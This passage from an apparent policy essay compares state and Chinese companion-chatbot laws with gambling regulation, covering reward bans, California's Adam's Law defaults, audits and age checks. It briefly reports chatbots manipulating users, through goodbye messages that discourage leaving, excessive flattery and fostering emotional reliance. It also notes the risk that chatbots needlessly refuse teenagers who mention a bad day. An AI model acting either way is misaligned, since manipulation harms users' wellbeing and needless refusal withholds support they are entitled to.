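The tools that are hardest for users to dismiss tend to carry the greatest risk for those who are emotionally dependent. This conflict is much weaker in gambling. A gambler who excludes herself may feel restless or miss the escape, but she usually keeps money she would have lost, and she didn't confide in the machine. Someone who excludes herself from a companion chatbot may lose the only place she talks about her worst nights. She could be in danger during the first week even if she would be better off after three months.

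A company should therefore ask people who want to exclude themselves whether they would prefer to stop at once or cut down over a few weeks. Someone who uses a chatbot to answer one question after another could probably stop immediately. Ray, the widower in the simulated conversations, might do better with half an hour each evening, then half an hour every other evening, with a weekly call with his son arranged before the first reduction. But each permitted session is another chance to carry on until three in the morning. Researchers could compare the two approaches among adults who have already decided to stop, and count relapses and crises.

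Covering more services doesn't always make a blocking tool safer. If the software blocked every chatbot at eleven, Lena could no longer move from one companion to the next, and she might get some sleep. But on a night when she was thinking of suicide, it would also block the chatbot she normally turned to. Any such limit should leave a way to reach a crisis line or another person, and the user should know about that option before the limit takes effect.

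## Do chatbot laws copy the parts of gambling regulation that work?

Chatbot companies introduced most of their break reminders and limits voluntarily and can withdraw them at any time. Lawmakers have begun to make some compulsory. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve American states with laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide or self-harm. Ten give minors extra protection.

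### The ban on unpredictable rewards

Several of these laws include a clause that uses the vocabulary of gambling research. The clause first appeared in early drafts of California's 2025 bill SB 243. It would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions, which is close to a definition of variable-ratio reinforcement. The legislature removed the clause before passing the bill. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes the final law's requirements as the most limited among the three West Coast laws and focused on disclosure.

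Colorado revived the idea in 2026, for minors only. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026), as amended by the state's House in April, prohibits a company from giving a minor "points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals" with the intent of increasing engagement. The governor signed the bill on 29 May. The General Assembly's official summary of the signed act, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), mentions only "points or rewards to encourage engagement", which would include predictable rewards. But the summary at the front of the April text also leaves out the word "unpredictable", so it was probably omitted just for brevity.

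Clauses in other states vary. One version of the Georgia General Assembly's *S. B. 540* had almost the same wording as Colorado's April text. Another version didn't mention points, and listed "variable or unpredictable rewards" as a manipulative technique, along with excessive praise and prompts to return for emotional support. The Oregon Legislature's *Enrolled Senate Bill 1546* is broader than either. It requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from delivering "a system of rewards or affirmations" that is meant to reinforce behaviour or maximise time spent, "either on a variable schedule or otherwise". Because of the words "or otherwise", the clause applies whether or not the user can predict the reward.

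Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have similar clauses. Protzmann's *AI Chatbot Companions* groups them with Georgia's and Oregon's as provisions against a system of rewards and affirmation designed to maximise engagement. Her description is too general to show whether these three states ban all such rewards, as Oregon does, or only unpredictable ones.

None of this copies gambling regulation. Regulators that permit gambling machines restrict features such as the speed of the game, the size of the stake and the celebration of losses. They don't ban unpredictable rewards, because a slot machine without them would no longer be a gambling product.

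### What the clause covers when every reply varies

The Colorado and Oregon clauses are narrower than a ban on everything unpredictable and pleasant, which would cover every chatbot because their replies all vary in quality. The table applies the clauses to features that a company offers to minors to increase their use.

| Feature | Colorado's April text | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| A badge after a random number of messages | Banned | Banned |
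| Ten points for each day of use | Allowed, because the user can predict them | Banned |
| A surprise picture from a companion | Banned if a picture is similar to points | Banned |
| Warm praise in every reply | Allowed under this clause | Possibly banned, as a system of affirmations |
| Replies that vary in quality | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| A button that regenerates the reply | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |

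A regulator could draw the line by asking whether the company could make the reward predictable, or remove it, without changing the replies. The company could easily do this with a badge or a surprise picture, but not with the quality of a joke. Nevada drew a similar line when it banned the near misses that Universal's software added to losing spins, but not those that came from the layout of the reels.

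Colorado's reference to intent may be harder to apply. If a company tested two versions of an app and kept the one with random badges because more teenagers came back to it, its records of the test would be good evidence of intent. If it kept the badges because users rated them highly, a prosecutor would have much less evidence, although the badges would affect teenagers in the same way. A company might also argue that a badge after a random number of messages doesn't come at an "interval", since psychologists use that word for schedules based on time. The Californian draft avoided this argument by naming both kinds of schedule.

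Oregon's clause on unpredictable rewards does little harm, because a chatbot is just as useful without random badges. But it probably won't achieve much. Nobody has shown that unpredictable rewards cause compulsive chatbot use, and the self-described addicts on Reddit complained mostly about getting what they wanted every time. Oregon's next clause looks more useful for them. It covers what a companion chatbot may produce when a user wants to end a conversation or cut down, and experiments have found a small effect there.

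### Adam's Law

California's second law, SB 1119, is much more ambitious. Legislators named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. It passed the state Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children* from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, and the governor signed it on 10 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) has the full text.

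A company that lets under-18s use a companion chatbot must apply four default settings, which only a parent can change:

- a limit of one hour on a single continuous session
- a limit of two hours a day across all the company's companion chatbots
- no push notifications
- no persistent memory of earlier conversations.

The law partly exempts users aged 16 and over from its rules on memory. If no parent has linked an account, the settings stay as they are. A parent can also block a child under 16 from the chatbot entirely.

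The company must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from doing things such as discouraging a child from taking breaks, suggesting that the child needs to return frequently, claiming to have emotions, encouraging reliance on it for emotional support, or using flattery "disproportionate to the context". The law's list does not ban unpredictable rewards. In the 2025 experiment, the goodbye message that kept people longest hinted at something more to come. The list does not clearly cover such hints either, unless a court treated them as discouraging a break.

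Default limits should affect far more children than voluntary ones, which gamblers rarely set. But the law doesn't define a session or state how long a child must wait before starting another. If a company treats two minutes of inactivity as the end of a session, a child could use both permitted hours with only a two-minute break between them. The daily limit also covers only one company's products, so a 15-year-old with three companies' apps could chat for six hours a day without a parent changing any settings. The defaults also allow her to use her two hours late at night, such as between one and three in the morning.

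The other defaults may matter more. With notifications off, a child who has put the phone down gets no prompt to pick it up again. With memory off, the chatbot can't adapt to her over several months. Turning memory off would also make the chatbot easier to test, because a laboratory's new account would behave roughly like a child's old one.

### Assessments and audits

Before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot, a company must assess the risk of four kinds of harm to children: physical or financial harm, severe psychological or emotional harm, serious invasions of privacy, and unlawful discrimination. It must describe how it evaluated each risk, and if it used only public benchmarks, it must justify running no other tests. That rule is sensible because current benchmarks reveal little about compulsive use. But the law doesn't list compulsive use as a harm, and if a girl loses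 an hour's sleep every night and gets worse marks, that might not count as severe psychological harm.

Independent auditors must later check whether the company follows the law. A gambling laboratory tests the product against the regulator's standard, but a Californian auditor mainly examines the company's policies and internal controls. The company also chooses its own method of evaluating harm, so auditors could approve two chatbots even if one tries much more often than the other to stop children from leaving. However, anyone with a test account could check whether a chatbot follows the one-hour limit and the ban on notifications.

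Outsiders will learn only part of what the auditors find. The state's Attorney General receives a summary and can obtain the full report for cause, but must keep it confidential. The company publishes a "high-level summary".

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Families can sue over actual harm, but emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress. Most compulsive use would probably not meet that standard.

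### The gap in early 2027

Since January 2026, SB 243 has required companies to remind users they know to be minors, every three hours, that the chatbot is artificial and that they should take a break. The first section of Adam's Law deletes this duty without setting a later date, so the deletion should take effect on 1 January 2027, as is normal for Californian laws passed the year before. The new default settings, safeguards and risk assessments start on 1 July 2027. If so, Californian law will require no break reminder for minors for six months. Companies would have little reason to remove a working reminder for so short a time, and evidence from gambling suggests that few children would have stopped using the chatbot because of it.

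From July, companies must provide "usage reminders" and periodically repeat that the chatbot is an AI, but the law doesn't set an interval. A company has until 1 January 2029 to complete its first audit, or until it first releases a companion chatbot if that is later. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032, which could leave out many specialist companion apps. In the 2025 audit of goodbye messages, such apps gave some of the most manipulative replies.

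### What adults get

The American laws would do almost nothing to help Ruth, the translator who means to stop at eleven and carries on until three. If she started chatting at nine in Washington State, whose law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the chatbot would have to tell her at nine, midnight and three that she is talking to an AI. New York already requires notices on this schedule. Ruth already knows she is talking to an AI, and the notices don't mention the time or her plan to stop. In California and Oregon she might get no notice, because companies must give adults one only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* explains.

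Some of these laws may not cover Ruth's chatbot. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) compares the exceptions in two of them. New York exempts products "primarily designed and marketed for" efficiency, research or technical assistance, which may or may not include ChatGPT. California exempts only products used solely for such purposes, so its law appears to cover ChatGPT. California's approach is better for people like Ruth, who seek company from a general assistant.

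China's measures on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, go further for adults. They include a reminder after two hours of continuous use, duties toward users who show signs of dependence, and a right to leave a conversation without obstruction. In the draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025, the reminder applied to users of any age. Under that rule, Ruth would get her first reminder at eleven, when she had meant to stop. But the measures exclude work assistants, so her case would depend on whether the authorities classified the product by its intended purpose or by how she uses it in the evenings.

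The duty to let users leave without obstruction is the easiest of the three Chinese duties to enforce, because a laboratory can test a chatbot by simulating users who say goodbye. The duty toward dependent users is much harder to carry out well, because most of the people a company's software flagged as dependent would not be.

New York's S9051B of October 2026 also addresses manipulative design. When the bill was still a proposal, Protzmann described it as an attempt to expand the state's existing law to deal with emotional dependence and manipulative engagement. The original law covers users of all ages but contains little beyond disclosure and suicide protocols.

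### Comparison with gambling regulation

The table compares gambling regulation, mostly in Britain, with the American state laws.

| | Gambling | Chatbots: minors | Chatbots: adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Licensing** | Companies need a licence to operate | None, though many states make a suicide protocol a condition of offering a chatbot | The same |
| **Product standards** | Minimum spin time, maximum stake, no celebration of losses | Default settings and banned outputs in California; limits on rewards in several states | Mostly disclosure |
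| **Testing** | Independent laboratories test against set standards | Company's own risk assessment before release in California, with independent audits from 2029 | Missing |
| **Data returns** | Sessions, spins and losses | Counts of crisis referrals in Colorado; audit summaries in California | Counts of crisis referrals in Colorado |
| **Limits** | Online customers get a prompt to set one; new machines must have them from June 2027 | One hour a session and two hours a day in California, unless a parent changes them | Missing |
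| **Self-exclusion** | One register covers all licensed online operators | Missing, though Californian parents can block under-16s | Missing |
| **Evaluation** | Before-and-after study of the 2021 slots rules | No requirement to study effects on use or harm | The same |

Most gambling protections exist for adults, so the gaps in the adult column are striking. Legislators have recognized that competent adults can gamble compulsively, but they have treated compulsive chatbot use mainly as a danger to children. The stories about lost sleep, deleted apps and abandoned work come from adults too, although children deserve priority and rules for them are easier to pass.

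Self-exclusion is the oddest omission, since it restricts only people who ask for it. A law could require each company to offer adults a binding exclusion from its own service, and to enforce any bedtime they set for themselves. This wouldn't require a register of chatbot users, which would create privacy problems.

Colorado is a clear example of the difference in data because its legislators dealt with both industries in the same year. A 2026 sports-betting bill that the General Assembly considered would stop online operators from accepting more than six deposits a day from one customer or sending bettors texts and push notifications. The signed version requires operators to send the state's Gaming Division their transaction data every year from February 2028, and the division will publish a report every three years from 2029, according to the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Bipartisan Legislation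 to Prevent Harms Caused by Addictive Sports Betting*. Chatbot companies must also report every year, from July 2027. The April text of the chatbot bill requires them to report the number of crisis referrals and describe their suicide protocols, but it does not require data on how long or how late people use the product.

That text does let the Attorney General require further figures on how well companies' safeguards work. If the final act kept this power, it might cover a few simple counts, such as how many minors use a chatbot after one in the morning. A count of crisis referrals is ambiguous by itself, because a rise could mean that more users are in crisis or that the company has got better at noticing them.

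### A study that finds the laws inadequate

Fraser and colleagues compared the laws of California and New York, as they stood in 2025, with an Australian industry code and OpenAI's policies. They sorted the measures into three groups. "Locks and blocks" keep out children or prevent harmful content. Relational measures address unhealthy relationships between users and chatbots. Accountability measures let outsiders check what the company does.

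The Australian code, OpenAI's policies, and the California and New York laws are each weak in at least one area. The Australian code is strongest on accountability. Companies must assess risks in writing, report every year, handle complaints and employ safety staff, and the maximum penalty is A$49.9 million. The code also applies to websites that distribute AI models, so it could cover some chatbots that people run on their own computers. But it contains few measures that address a user's relationship with a chatbot. OpenAI's policies have the most developed measures of this kind, such as moving a distressed user to a less emotive model, but nobody outside the company can enforce them. California and New York rely largely on lawsuits by people who have already suffered harm.

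The study examines only legal texts, so it shows that the rules have gaps but can't show which regime reduces harm. The paper discloses that one of the three researchers, Ciriello, has an honorary advisory role with the Australian regulator that enforces the code, which may matter because the paper calls the Australian approach the most balanced. The study predates Adam's Law, which addresses part of its criticism by combining all three kinds of measure, but only for children.

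Fraser and colleagues mainly propose a general duty of care, which would require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and to act in users' best interests. It could help someone like Ruth, whose problem is not on any list of banned outputs. But a company could reasonably ask what the duty requires it to do for her at eleven o'clock, and a court would have little research to guide its answer. The researchers expect companies to press for precise rules, and note that such pressure turned Britain's planned duty of care for online platforms into a set of specific requirements. Some precision is useful, because the Gambling Commission can check the minimum length of a spin with a stopwatch, whereas "best interests" would take years of lawsuits to define. A duty of care would work better alongside measurable rules, covering harms they miss, than in place of them.

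### Age checks, speech and overreach

Any law that protects only minors gives companies a reason to find out every user's age. Protzmann notes that knowing users' ages is in tension with collecting as little personal data as possible. Under California's fairly restrained approach, a phone's operating system or app store sends the chatbot company an age bracket, so the company doesn't need to see a passport. The bracket depends on what the phone's owner entered, so a child who borrows a parent's phone will appear to be an adult.

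A Californian company can instead skip the age check and treat everyone as a child, but then it may not relax the time limits for anyone until it actually knows that the person is an adult. An adult could therefore find that her chatbot stops after an hour until she proves her age. Companies can also bar minors altogether, as Character.AI did with open-ended chat. They would then escape most of the law's duties. The GUARD Act, a bill before the US Congress, would bar minors from all AI companions and require age verification for every chatbot user. Fraser and colleagues accept age limits but want companies to introduce them gradually, because some children have come to rely on a chatbot.

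Free speech objections apply to some provisions more than others. A ban on random badges restricts very little expression, whereas a ban on excessive flattery restricts the words a chatbot may produce, and a company can't easily predict which compliments a court would find disproportionate. Limits on hours fall in between, because they also restrict a teenager's access to information. Colorado's April text states that it doesn't authorise content moderation that violates the US Constitution, but courts would still have to decide which moderation does. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat chatbot output as protected speech.

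The industry also complains that legislators are replacing parents' judgment. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, asked Georgia's governor to veto SB 540 and pointed to the parental tools its members had developed. Adam's Law partly answers this objection, because parents can change every default. Its defaults matter most for children whose parents never open the settings, and parental tools don't help those children.

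Vague wording is a more serious form of overreach. A company that faces a penalty for encouraging "reliance" on emotional support may train its chatbot to turn away any teenager who mentions a bad day. In August 2026, Colorado's Attorney General proposed rules on what counts as a reasonable measure against simulated emotional dependence. Tobey and colleagues report that the factors include how effective the available safeguards are and whether the company tested and monitored them. Such rules would be more useful if they also counted needless refusals as failures.

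### Finding out whether the laws work

Because the starting dates differ, researchers could measure the effects. Suppose that in early 2027, 12% of teenage chatbot users chat after one in the morning on a typical school night, both in California and in states without time limits. A year after California's limits begin, the share is 9% there and 11% elsewhere. California's share would probably have fallen by one point without the limits, so the law's estimated effect is a drop of about two points. Researchers would need to count use across all apps.

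Researchers couldn't compare California with other states if companies applied California's settings everywhere, and Protzmann expects growing pressure on companies to adopt uniform standards. Uniform settings might be good for teenagers in other states, but researchers could then only compare the country before and after the change, as the Gambling Commission did with online slots. They would need records from before 1 July 2027 for either comparison, and Adam's Law doesn't require companies to provide them.
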